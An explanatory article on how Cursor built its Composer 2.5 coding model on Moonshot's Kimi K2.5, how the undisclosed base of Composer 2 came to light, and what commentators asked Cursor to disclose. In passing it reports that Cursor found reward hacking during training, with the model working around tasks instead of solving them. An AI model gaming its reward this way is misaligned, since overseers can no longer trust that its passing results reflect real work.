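# What Cursor disclosed about the training of Composer 2.5, and what observers asked it to disclose

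## Cursor, the Composer models and how such a model is made

Composer 2.5 is an AI model for writing software. The American company Cursor released it on 18 May 2026 and offers it only through its own programming tools. The model derives from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI trained and published for anyone to download. Two months before releasing Composer 2.5, Cursor had launched a predecessor, Composer 2, without saying that it also derived from Kimi K2.5. Outsiders worked out the connection, and Moonshot confirmed it in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it named the base model and described parts of the training, but some commentators said the disclosures still deserved scrutiny.

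### A seller of other companies' models

Cursor's main product is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. A programmer describes a change in plain language, and a language model searches the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has a result to show. A layer of software between the model and the project, called the harness, supplies the model with tools, files and instructions. The company, whose corporate name is Anysphere, is based in San Francisco and launched its first assistant in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026).

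At first Cursor made only the harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, recounts that the company sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models long before it had one of its own. The business grew quickly. *Cursor Ships Composer 2*, on the site DevOps.com, put its annualized revenue in February 2026 at $2 billion, with over a million daily users and 50,000 business customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, directly to programmers, so Cursor was buying models from its main competitors.

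Cursor's staff give cost and speed as the reasons for training a model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, compared a model to a storage drive because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can hold only so much. A general model uses some of that capacity for matters a programmer never asks about. Cassano argued that if Cursor uses all of it for software engineering, a smaller and cheaper model can match a larger one. The concern with speed is older. In its October 2025 launch post, *Composer*, Cursor traced the project back to Tab, its small model for completing code as a person types. The company said it had learned from Tab that developers want the smartest model that still answers fast enough to keep them working.

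The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that large general models had overtaken earlier small, specialised coding models. This fits what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", that methods that simply use more computation and data tend to win. Cassano replied that the large laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models are already partly specialised, and that Cursor is scaling up data too, but for a single task. That answer is fair, but it doesn't explain why a company that wants a model only for software engineering should start from somebody else's general-purpose model. Cassano's reason for doing so was that users would have waited very long for a useful model if Cursor had first learned to pretrain and worked up from there.

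### Four releases in seven months

| Model | Released | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 29 October 2025 | 40.0% | 56.9% |
| Composer 1.5 | 9 February 2026 | 47.9% | 65.9% |
| Composer 2 | 19 March 2026 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 18 May 2026 | 69.3% | 79.8% |

The dates come from Willison's *Composer* (2025), TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026), Bloomberg Government and Digital Applied (2026). The scores are Cursor's own, from its *Introducing Composer 2* and its current product page. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bugs from real projects in several programming languages. Cursor also reports results on CursorBench, its private test, but these are not directly comparable across releases because the company keeps making the test harder.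 Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the version current at its launch and 52.2% on the version Cursor used for Composer 2.5.

The gains in Composer 1 and 1.5 came from reinforcement learning. Composer 2 was the first that Cursor also put through continued pretraining. Composer 2.5 started from the same point as Composer 2, with more training and some new methods.

### The stages, with one bug as the example

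One CursorBench task can show what each stage of training contributes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) includes a shortened version of it. An engineer complains that a program reported "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts had succeeded, and asks the agent to look at the code and the logs. The cause is a build tool that mistranslates one feature of the programming language, so that the error from an early attempt survives and resurfaces after a later attempt has worked. Cursor keeps this task for testing, but its training tasks have the same general form.

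The first stage is pretraining, which Moonshot carried out in the case of Composer 2.5. The model's parameters start as random numbers. The model receives text and code and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and training makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss. After the fragment `for (let attempt = 1; attempt <=`, a well-trained model gives a high probability to a token like `MAX_RETRIES`. The model learns the grammar of programming languages, the usual shape of a retry loop and much else from an enormous number of such predictions. A model fresh from this stage will often just continue the engineer's complaint. Laboratories therefore usually train a model further before they publish it, and Kimi K2.5 could already work as a coding agent when Cursor adopted it.

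Moonshot then released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model, which means that others can download its trained parameters, also called weights. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model or train it further, whereas customers of Claude or GPT can only send requests to the owner's servers. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 "open-source", but "open-weight" is more exact, since having the parameters does not mean having the data used to train them.

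Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 based on its running cost and three internal tests: coding knowledge, the ability to track a changing state, and perplexity on Cursor's own code. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if there were four equally likely options.

In continued pretraining, which Cassano calls mid-training, Cursor repeats the prediction exercise, starting from the downloaded parameters and using mostly code. The model learns more libraries and common patterns, and in the example the training data might cover the build tool and its known faults. To check that continued pretraining improves the finished agent, the Cursor Research Team trained three versions of a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each version received a different amount of continued pretraining,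 then a short round of worked examples and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss later earned higher rewards. Three results from one small model are weak evidence, though the direction is as expected.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets the engineer's complaint inside a sandboxed copy of a working computer, with the same tools it will have in the product. It reads files, searches logs, edits code and runs tests. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran this part of the computation for Cursor, mentioned fifty turns as a typical length. At the end of a rollout, the model receives a reward from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles, or from another model acting as judge.

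Cursor lets the model try each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In the simplest form of the method, if the rewards for a group of *G* attempts are *r*₁ to *r*_G, attempt *i* has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

and training makes the steps of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. Suppose that two of four attempts trace the fault to the build tool and earn 1, while two merely rewrite the loop and earn 0. The first pair get +0.5 and the second pair −0.5. If all four earn the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is why a developer needs ever harder tasks as the model improves.

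Cassano said that in mid-training the model learns to write code but cannot tell correct code from incorrect code, and that reinforcement learning pushes it towards writing correct code.

The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for paying users on rented or owned machines. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the faster variant, which is Cursor's default, costs six times as much. Customers receive the model's answers but not its parameters, so outsiders can't directly inspect what the model started from. They have to rely on what Cursor discloses or on traces it leaves by accident.

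### A trillion parameters, 32 billion at a time

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists Kimi K2.5 at 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The two numbers differ because Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a large set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Despite the name, an expert need not specialize in a subject such as Python or build tools.

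Kimi K2.5 uses about 3% of its parameters to process each token. By the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per active parameter, that is about 64 billion operations per token, compared with about 2 trillion for a dense model of the same total size. The machines must still hold all the experts in memory, and Dzhulgakov put a full copy of the weights at about a terabyte. The design therefore gives Kimi K2.5 the capacity of a very large model at a running cost closer to that of a much smaller one, which partly explains Composer's price.

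Routing tokens to experts also complicates reinforcement learning. Fireworks' software generated the rollouts for Composer 2 and Cursor's software computed the updates, and tiny rounding differences could lead the two to route the same token to different experts. The update would then use different experts from the ones that produced the rollout. Cursor addressed this by recording the router's selections during the rollout and reusing them in the update, except where they looked implausible.

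Further training of this kind changes the values of the parameters but not their number or arrangement. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* therefore lists the same two figures for Composer 2.5 as Cursor gives for Kimi.

### From scratch, in-house, or on an open-weight base

Three similar descriptions of a model's origin mean different things. A model is trained "from scratch" if its developer started with random parameters and did the pretraining itself. A model is "built on an open-weight base" if its developer started with parameters that another developer had trained and published, so it cannot also be from scratch. "Trained in-house" means that the developer ran the training, whatever parameters it started with, so the term can apply to either kind of model. Composer 2.5 was built on an open-weight base, and it was trained in-house in the sense that Cursor ran the continued pretraining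 and the reinforcement learning, with Fireworks as a contractor for at least the first Kimi-based version.

A company can therefore truthfully call a model its own and still give many readers the wrong idea. When Composer 1 appeared, Cursor's list of product updates called it "our first coding model", and InfoQ's *Cursor 2.0 Expands Composer Capabilities for Context-Aware Development* called it Cursor's "in-house AI model". Neither phrase was false, but the launch post did not name a base model. Willison noticed the omission on the day of the release and asked whether Cursor had started from an open-weight model such as Qwen or GLM, another Chinese model family. Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, was asked the same question on the forum Hacker News and replied that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning.

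According to Cassano's later account, Cursor took up reinforcement learning before pretraining, so Composer 1 too almost certainly began as another developer's model, whichever it was. Even Cassano used "our own model" in two senses in the same interview, first explaining why Cursor began "training our own models" and later hoping that the next versions would be "our own model" instead of one with an open-source base.

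Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, names Kimi K2.5 as the starting checkpoint for Composer 2.5. The post also says that Cursor is training "a significantly larger model from scratch" with ten times the total compute. This is a separate, future model, which Cursor is developing with a new partner.

### SpaceX and the change of name

The partner was SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It was formerly called xAI and makes the Grok models. In April 2026 SpaceX got the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work, and Cursor got the use of SpaceX's computers for training. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5 in May, it was still a separate company, but its prospective buyer ran a competing laboratory.

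Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. By then SpaceX had announced that it would buy Cursor outright. The purchase took effect on 14 August 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). In its notice of the sale, Cursor cited another model, Grok 4.6, as an early example of what the combined company could build.

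In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed Cursor and Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding agent, as separate places to use Grok 4.5. On 30 November, Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that Cursor had become Grok Build but kept its popular harness. Composer 2.5 has kept its name, and as of early December 2026 Cursor's product page, *Composer*, offers it at the launch price beneath a banner announcing the new brand. The page still names Kimi K2.5 as the model's base and says the company is training the larger model from scratch.

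## How the base of Composer 2 came to light

Cursor first faced questions about a base model in October 2025, when a Hacker News user asked Sasha Rush whether Composer 1 was a fine-tune of an open-source model. Rush mentioned only the company's focus on reinforcement learning. Another user in the same discussion of Cursor's launch post wrote, "So, yes, but you won't say what the base model is?" Rush did not reply to that, or to two other people who asked what the base was and whether Cursor had trained the model from scratch.

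When another user asked whether Cheetah, an earlier preview of the model, came from Grok, Rush called that "straight up untrue" and said Cursor had developed both Cheetah and Composer in-house. But Willison, in a note on Cursor's post the same day, called Rush's answers about the base evasive. That seems fair, because the question about the base was a yes-or-no question, and Rush answered by talking about reinforcement learning without saying which parameters it started from.

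Outsiders had to guess the base model. One researcher in the thread named GLM-4.5 or GLM-4.6, partly because traces of Chinese turned up in the model's reasoning. Such traces suggest a Chinese base but can't show which one. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* treated it as established that Cursor and its competitor Windsurf relied on Chinese models. Months later, another Hacker News user asserted that Composer 1 was Qwen but gave no evidence when asked.

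### The launch post and the identifier

In its launch post for Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, Cursor credited the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said provided a much stronger base for reinforcement learning. VentureBeat repeated this explanation in its coverage of the launch. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, so a specialist could infer that Composer 2 was built on one, but not whether that model was Cursor's own. The post did not mention Kimi or Moonshot.

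The name of the base model came out within a day. Cursor's editor lets users set the address to which it sends requests meant for OpenAI's models. A developer who goes by Fynn was experimenting with this setting and, according to VentureBeat, routed the editor's traffic through a proxy, a program that lets its user read messages on their way to the server. One message contained the internal name of the model behind Composer 2, `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces Fynn's post of 19 March, in which Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" and told Cursor to "at least rename the model ID".

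| Part of the identifier | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| `accounts/anysphere/models` | Models in the account of Anysphere, Cursor's corporate name |
| `kimi-k2p5` | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point |
| `rl` | Reinforcement learning |
| `0317` | 17 March, two days before the launch |
| `s515` | Training step 515 |
| `fast` | The faster variant |

*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) acknowledges that the readings of `0317` and `s515` are guesses from common engineering practice. The reading of `kimi-k2p5` requires little guesswork. Engineers can call a model whatever they like, but it is hard to see why anyone at Cursor would put a Moonshot product's name on an unrelated model.

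However, the label included reinforcement learning but not the continued pretraining that Cursor had announced the same day. Fynn's "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" therefore omitted that stage, and *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* rightly calls the phrase an oversimplification. The label also could not show the terms on which Cursor was using Kimi.

### The tokenizer and the deleted posts

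Han Heloir Yan reports in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* (2026) that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer, found it identical to Kimi's and judged Composer 2 "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model".

A tokenizer splits text into the tokens a model reads. Developers fix its vocabulary before pretraining, and the model then learns a separate set of parameters for each entry. Developers who continue training an existing model normally keep its tokenizer, because replacing it would discard part of what the model has learned. Two tokenizers built independently would almost never be identical.

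A match is therefore expected if Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but other explanations remain possible. Moonshot publishes the tokenizer with the weights, so another company could use it for a model trained from scratch. Models in one family also commonly share a tokenizer, so the match might not distinguish Kimi K2.5 from an older Kimi. Du's "almost certainly" was about right. Together with the identifier, the match left little room for doubt, because otherwise Cursor would have had to use Moonshot's tokenizer for an unrelated model and then name that model after Kimi.

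Du also tagged Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, and asked why the company wasn't respecting Kimi's licence or paying fees. Two other Moonshot employees also posted. Heloir Yan writes that they confirmed the connection between the models, while *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reports that they denied Cursor had any authorization. All these posts soon disappeared, and some onlookers speculated that Cursor had hurriedly paid for a licence once the story spread.

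deepakness, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, offers a duller explanation, which is that Cursor had obtained Kimi through its contractor Fireworks AI, and that the Moonshot employees had not heard about the arrangement. This is the likelier story, though nobody has published the contract or its date. A pretraining team can recognize its own tokenizer without knowing what the sales staff have signed. The posts were good evidence about the model's ancestry and weak evidence about Cursor's permission to use it, and their deletion proves nothing either way.

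### What Moonshot and Cursor then said

On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor on the launch and said Moonshot was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided "the foundation". The post, which Willison (2026) reproduced in full, described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and high-compute reinforcement learning. It added that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

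This post came from Moonshot, the company that had made the base, and it also corrected Fynn's account of the training. Moonshot had an interest in claiming credit for a popular American product, but people at Cursor agreed with the claim the same day. The post also withdrew, in effect, what Moonshot's employees had said about permission. It did not explain what the partnership covered or who had signed agreements with whom. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* notes that Moonshot had edited the post and that the original wording is not public.

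Cursor confirmed the base in stages. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, first wrote that Composer 2 had "started from an open-source base" and that Cursor would do full pretraining in the future. Robinson also said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute and that Cursor was complying with the licence, but did not name Kimi. According to deepakness, Robinson named Kimi only after people complained, and quoted Moonshot's congratulation in support. Heloir Yan gives Robinson's wording as "Since people really want me to say this: KIMI K2.5".

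Aman Sanger, another co-founder, gave the fullest reply. He wrote that Cursor had evaluated many base models on "perplexity-based evals" and that Kimi K2.5 was the strongest. He called the failure to mention Kimi in the launch post "a miss" and promised that Cursor would fix this for the next model.

Sanger promised that Cursor would name the base in its next launch post, but made no commitment about data, compute or the models already released. By 6 April, Cursor had added a link to its technical report to the Composer 2 launch post, but the post still did not name Kimi as the model's base.

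### Oversight or choice

Some people thought the criticism was overblown. In mirzap's Hacker News thread on Fynn's discovery, one commenter argued that Cursor had been fairly open, since it had announced continued pretraining and had never claimed a full pretraining run. Another noted that companies often rebrand other firms' products without saying so. Cursor's defenders could add that it admitted the omission within about a day and that the supplier was content. The unchanged identifier also looks more like an oversight than part of a careful plan to hide Kimi.

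According to deepakness, the whole affair was a miscommunication and nobody was in the wrong. That explains the quarrel between Moonshot's employees and Cursor well. It does not explain the launch post, because Cursor's staff knew which model they had downloaded, whatever Moonshot's staff knew about the Fireworks arrangement.

They also knew people wanted to be told. Rush had faced the question repeatedly in October, and Cursor then released Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 without answering it. Even after Fynn's discovery, when concealment could no longer achieve anything, Robinson's first reply referred only to an "open-source base". An oversight by the author of one blog post is unlikely to explain all of this.

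Fynn also reported, according to VentureBeat, that Composer 1.5 had blocked the kind of interception that exposed the identifier. Fynn thought the lack of a block in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight", and Cursor soon added one. If it was an oversight, the unchanged name is weaker evidence of innocence than it first appears, because Cursor may have assumed that no outsider would see it. But companies have ordinary reasons to block interception, such as keeping people from copying their prompts or using their models outside the product, so the block doesn't show that Cursor was hiding the name of a base.

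Cursor also had reasons not to name the base. VentureBeat and Heloir Yan both point to its $29.3 billion valuation, which rested partly on the idea that it was an AI research company, and to the awkwardness of using a Chinese model. Heloir Yan thinks openness would have served Cursor better, because it could have boasted of how far it had improved the best open coding model. Scores that Cursor published later support this only in part. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, a gain Cursor could have advertised. On SWE-bench Multilingual, however, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, against Moonshot's own figure of 73.0% for Kimi, so readers of a launch table that included Kimi might have asked what Cursor's training had added on that benchmark.

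Most likely somebody at Cursor decided not to name the base, or the company had fallen into a habit of not naming it. The October exchange is the main evidence for this. Sanger's "miss" fits a bad decision as well as a lapse of memory, and no internal document has come out to settle the matter. Accusing Cursor of outright lying would go too far, because it did not claim to have done the original pretraining in the launch post or in the replies from Rush, Robinson and Sanger.

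In the Hacker News thread, Willison had no complaint about Cursor fine-tuning open-weight models and praised the results, but he thought that "deliberately hiding" the base was disrespectful to the researchers who had created it. His objection doesn't depend on the licence or on whether any customer was worse off.

### Why Cursor chose Kimi

Cursor gave a proper account in late March. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush introduced the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, named Kimi K2.5 as the open base model and thanked the team behind it. The report includes an appendix on how Cursor chose the base. Cursor considered several open models, including DeepSeek V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GLM-5, from Zhipu, and compared them on three tests of its own.

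The first, FreshBench, measures knowledge of programming. Cursor looked for moments when an earlier Composer had to read a library's source code or search the web to finish a task. It turned what the model had looked up into questions with short answers, and had an agent with web access check them. The score is the share of questions a model answers correctly.

In the state-tracking test, a model is given a long series of edits to a file and must write out the final version. Cursor measures the average distance, in characters, between the model's version and the correct one. Coding agents need this ability because they often have to keep track of dozens of their own changes before making the next one.

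The last test uses Cursor's private code, which other developers should not have had in their training data. Cursor joins the files in alphabetical order and adds up the model's loss over all tokens.

| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
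| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi beat GLM-5 on all three tests, but DeepSeek beat Kimi on two of them. Kimi's reconstructed files were about 30% further from the correct version than DeepSeek's, and its total loss was 17.5% higher. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* prints DeepSeek's two winning figures in bold.

These results are hard to reconcile with what Sanger had written a few days earlier. The loss on Cursor's code is the only one of the three tests that measures perplexity, and Kimi did not have the best result on it. A difference in tokenizers could explain the discrepancy. Perplexity depends on the average loss per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens lowers it without improving the model. For Kimi to have lower perplexity than DeepSeek, its tokenizer would have to produce over 17.5% more tokens than DeepSeek's from the same code. Cursor published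 no token counts, but that is a large difference, and total loss would still be the fairer comparison because it covers the same text for every model. Sanger may instead have had other tests in mind, or may have been summarizing loosely.

In the report, Cursor gives a more modest explanation. It says it chose Kimi for its generally strong performance and for other considerations, but the only one it names is efficiency on Cursor's own infrastructure. Efficiency is a sensible reason for a company that sells speed and low prices, but Cursor gives no figures for it and doesn't say how it weighed efficiency against the tests. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Kimi was the best choice, though they can see it was a reasonable one.

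Cursor left coding-agent benchmarks out of the selection on the grounds that reinforcement learning changes a model's skill as an agent so much that its starting level predicts little. This affected the outcome, because in the report's main results GLM-5 beats Kimi K2.5 on all three agent benchmarks when both run in Cursor's harness, scoring 42.7% against 36.0% on CursorBench.

The tests Cursor did use have oddities too. GPT-5.4 scored 103 on state tracking, worse than any of the three candidates, although it beat them all on FreshBench. FreshBench consists of questions about things that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. If those models came from the same family as one of the candidates, the questions would tend to cover what that family doesn't know and so lower that candidate's score. Cursor named the base of Composer 2 in the report but not the bases of Composer 1 and 1.5,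 so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened to GLM-5.

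## What Cursor said at the launch of Composer 2.5 and what commentators asked for

When Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, it wrote in its launch post that the model was "built on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, so Cursor disclosed both the parameters it started from and the company that made them. The statement is near the top of the post, after the benchmark charts and before the account of the training.

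That sentence fulfilled Sanger's promise from March, which *Cursor’s Composer 2 started from Kimi* quotes: "We'll fix that for the next model."

By May, however, the company had little to lose by keeping it. Anyone who followed the subject already knew what Composer 2 was derived from, and Cursor had published a technical report about it. If Cursor had left Kimi out of the new post, users would first have asked whether the base was still the same. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that Cursor would volunteer the name of a base nobody had identified. Cursor could have shown that it would by naming the bases of Composer 1 and 1.5, but the post doesn't mention those models.

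The wording is also slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means that Cursor went back to Moonshot's published parameters and redid its own training from there, but "built on" would also be true if Cursor had continued training the finished Composer 2. Either way, the model derives from Moonshot's, but the difference matters to anyone adding up how much training went into it.

Cursor also did not explain why it stayed with Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and the two have the same base architecture, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a launch-day newsletter article. The likely reason is timing, since Cursor had probably begun training Composer 2.5 before K2.6 came out.

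### What the launch post covers

Apart from results and prices, the post is mostly about training methods. The table lists what Cursor wrote on each subject and the questions it left unanswered.

| Subject | What Cursor stated | What the post leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot | The licence, and the terms on which Cursor got access |
| Continued pretraining | The optimizer (the procedure that computes each change to the parameters) and how Cursor spread its work over many GPUs | The data |
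| Reinforcement learning | A new method that gives the model a written hint at the point where it made a mistake | Who or what writes the hints |
| Synthetic tasks | 25 times as many as for Composer 2, with one example of how Cursor makes them | The actual number, the projects they came from and the model that generated them |
| Reward hacking (earning the reward through a shortcut) | Two cases, and the use of monitoring tools to find them | How often it happened, and whether the finished model still does it |
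| Safety tests | Nothing | Whether Cursor ran any, and with what results |
| Next model | A larger one, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI on its Colossus 2 computing cluster | A release date |

Cursor's disclosures vary widely in detail. It reports that one optimizer step takes 0.2 seconds and that one way of arranging the computation fits on 8 GPUs where a simpler one would need 16, but it does not name any source of training data.

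Much of this has an innocent explanation. The post appeared in the research section of Cursor's site, and companies use such sections to show other engineers what their teams can do. Describing a clever way of arranging GPUs is good advertising and gives away little, because a competitor still needs the data and the machines. A list of datasets would help a competitor more. Commercial caution is a weaker explanation for the silence about the licence, since Robinson had already discussed it publicly in March, although companies rarely discuss such terms in product announcements anyway.

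Readers who wanted more detail had to turn to documents about Composer 2. Cursor's product page for Composer lists the launch post for Composer 2.5 and the technical report on Composer 2, but no technical report on Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the article in The Batch, says that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe again, with some changes. That is a reasonable assumption, because the launch post describes the same base and the same main stages. But Cursor also wrote that it had made several improvements to its training system, and it did not say which parts of the older report still applied. The Composer 2 report is therefore probably accurate about the outline of Composer 2.5's training, but readers can't be sure about the details.

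### False statements, omissions and claims nobody can check

In March, *Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi* argued that if a company is vague about where its model started, people begin to ask what else it has left out. Some of the commentary on Composer 2.5 followed this pattern. With the base model settled, critics asked about the data, the tests and the figures.

Their complaints are easier to judge if we separate false statements, omissions and claims that nobody outside Cursor can check, because each calls for a different remedy. Cursor could correct a false statement and publish what it had left out. A longer post would not help much with claims that outsiders can't check, because they would need evidence they could examine themselves or access to run their own tests.

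The critics below complained that the launch post left things out and made claims they could not check. None of them pointed to a false statement about the training in the post.

Handy AI listed the most objections. Its author, who signs as Jake and claims to have been a Cursor fan from the first day, objected that Cursor used its own benchmark, had credited the Beijing laboratory only after community pressure over Composer 2, published no system card with the launch, and let customers use the model only inside Cursor's products. The last objection concerns the product rather than disclosure.

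The missing system card is the most substantial point. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its training, tests, limits and risks. Jake didn't say what Cursor's should have contained, but the same article shows why one would have been useful. It describes the model's safety posture as "permissive by default, for better and worse", without citing a test. Readers had nowhere to check whether that was true or how permissive the model was. This matters for a coding agent because it runs commands on its user's computer. Moonshot's tests of the original Kimi K2.5 were no substitute, because Cursor's further training was meant to change how the model behaves.

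This is a strong complaint about an omission, but the lack of a published document shows only that customers had no results to read. Cursor may have done safety testing without publishing it.

Handy AI's version of the objection to the benchmark is weaker. CursorBench is private, so outsiders can't inspect its tasks or rerun them, but Cursor's case for the model did not rest on CursorBench alone. The article itself also lists results on two public benchmarks. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%, below GPT-5.5's 82.7%.

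Outsiders could also test the finished model, even though it had no public interface for other companies' software. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, ran Composer 2.5 through Cursor's own tools and published measurements on 20 May, two days after the launch. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the firm's index for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its maker's own tool and at a high effort setting. These results roughly support what Cursor's figures implied, that the model came close to the leaders at a much lower price.

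Handy AI quotes a Hacker News commenter, PUSH_AX, who disagreed, mocking "whatever these evals are" and writing that the model "wasn't even close in practice". One person's experience can't refute a benchmark result, but the comment shows that a private test does little to persuade someone whose own work with the model went badly.

Handy AI's remark about late credit concerns an omission in March that Cursor had since corrected. Jake acknowledged "more transparent attribution this time around", but added that it did not help customers who could not use a Chinese base model at all. That objection is to the base model itself, so no disclosure could resolve it.

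### The data and the maker of the tasks

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* is mostly favourable to Cursor and presents Composer 2.5 as proof that specialist models still have a place. However, its list of specifications marks the additional pretraining data and the fine-tuning data as undisclosed, and it later notes that Cursor did not disclose which model generated the synthetic tasks.

The Batch regularly includes a line about undisclosed information in its reports on new models, so the entry about data is less of an accusation than it looks when quoted alone. Its article on Moonshot's own release, *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, also lists training data as undisclosed. Cursor's omission is ordinary, since its supplier withheld the same information, but readers who want to know what Composer 2.5 was trained on are missing details from both companies.

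Cursor could answer the more specific question about the task generator in a sentence. An earlier version of Composer would be an unremarkable answer, but if the generator was a competitor's model, people would want to know whether the competitor allowed that use. Cursor says on its product page that earlier versions of Composer set up the environments in which a new version trains, but setting up an environment is different from creating tasks, so the question remains open.

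The article, from a specialist newsletter, also shows that readers can misunderstand what Cursor disclosed. It describes a synthetic task in which the model has to delete a feature from an application and clean up what remains. In the example Cursor had published, an agent deletes the feature beforehand, and the model in training has to rebuild it.

### Doubts about how much Cursor had added

It was mostly developers on Hacker News who complained that nobody could check Cursor's claims. One said it was still unclear how much Cursor's reinforcement learning had improved Kimi K2.5. This commenter thought Cursor's account of it might be partly marketing, since Kimi was already strong and outsiders couldn't verify the gain.

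That goes too far in one respect, because an outsider can download Kimi K2.5, subscribe to Cursor, run both on the same public tasks and measure the difference. But Cursor changed several things at once, including the number of tasks, the hints and the optimizer, and its launch post gives no results with any one of these changes left out, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. Handy AI made a milder version of the same point when it called the training methods interesting but left open whether users would feel any benefit from them.

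Another commenter wondered how Cursor had calculated its reported figure that about 85% of the total compute behind the model came from its own additional training. Checking this would require knowing how much compute Cursor and Moonshot each used, and those amounts can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

Few professional commentators raised this difficulty. Handy AI and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* both repeated the 85% as fact. The BestHub article also concluded that most of the model's capabilities came from Cursor's work, which does not follow, because the 85% measures only computation. Artificial Analysis handled the figure better by writing "with Cursor reporting" before it, which made clear that the claim was Cursor's.

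Hardly any of these commentators formally demanded anything from Cursor. They noted what was missing or said what they doubted. Their points are restated below as requests.

| Information wanted | Who raised the matter | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A system card | Handy AI | Omission |
| The data for further pretraining and fine-tuning | *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* | Omission |
| The name of the model that generated the synthetic tasks | *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* | Omission |
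| Results that do not depend on Cursor's private benchmark | Handy AI and PUSH_AX | Claim outsiders can't check |
| Evidence of what reinforcement learning added to Kimi K2.5 | A Hacker News commenter | Claim outsiders can't check |
| The calculation behind the 85% | A Hacker News commenter | Claim outsiders can't check |

Outside testers had already partly met the request for independent results. Cursor could meet the other requests only by publishing more. For the request about the 85%, it would also need a figure for Moonshot's training that outsiders had reason to trust.

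### Those who thought Cursor had disclosed enough

Other commentators saw the launch as a good example of openness. AI Tech Connect's *What this means for coding-agent buyers* called Cursor "unusually transparent about the recipe". BestHub's headline described the model as "Openly Built on Kimi".

There is a real case for this view, because Cursor disclosed more than it had to. It named its supplier, explained a new training method with a worked example and gave engineers enough detail about its optimizer to try something similar. It also described two embarrassing episodes in which the model worked around a task instead of solving it. No outsider had discovered these, so Cursor could have left them out.

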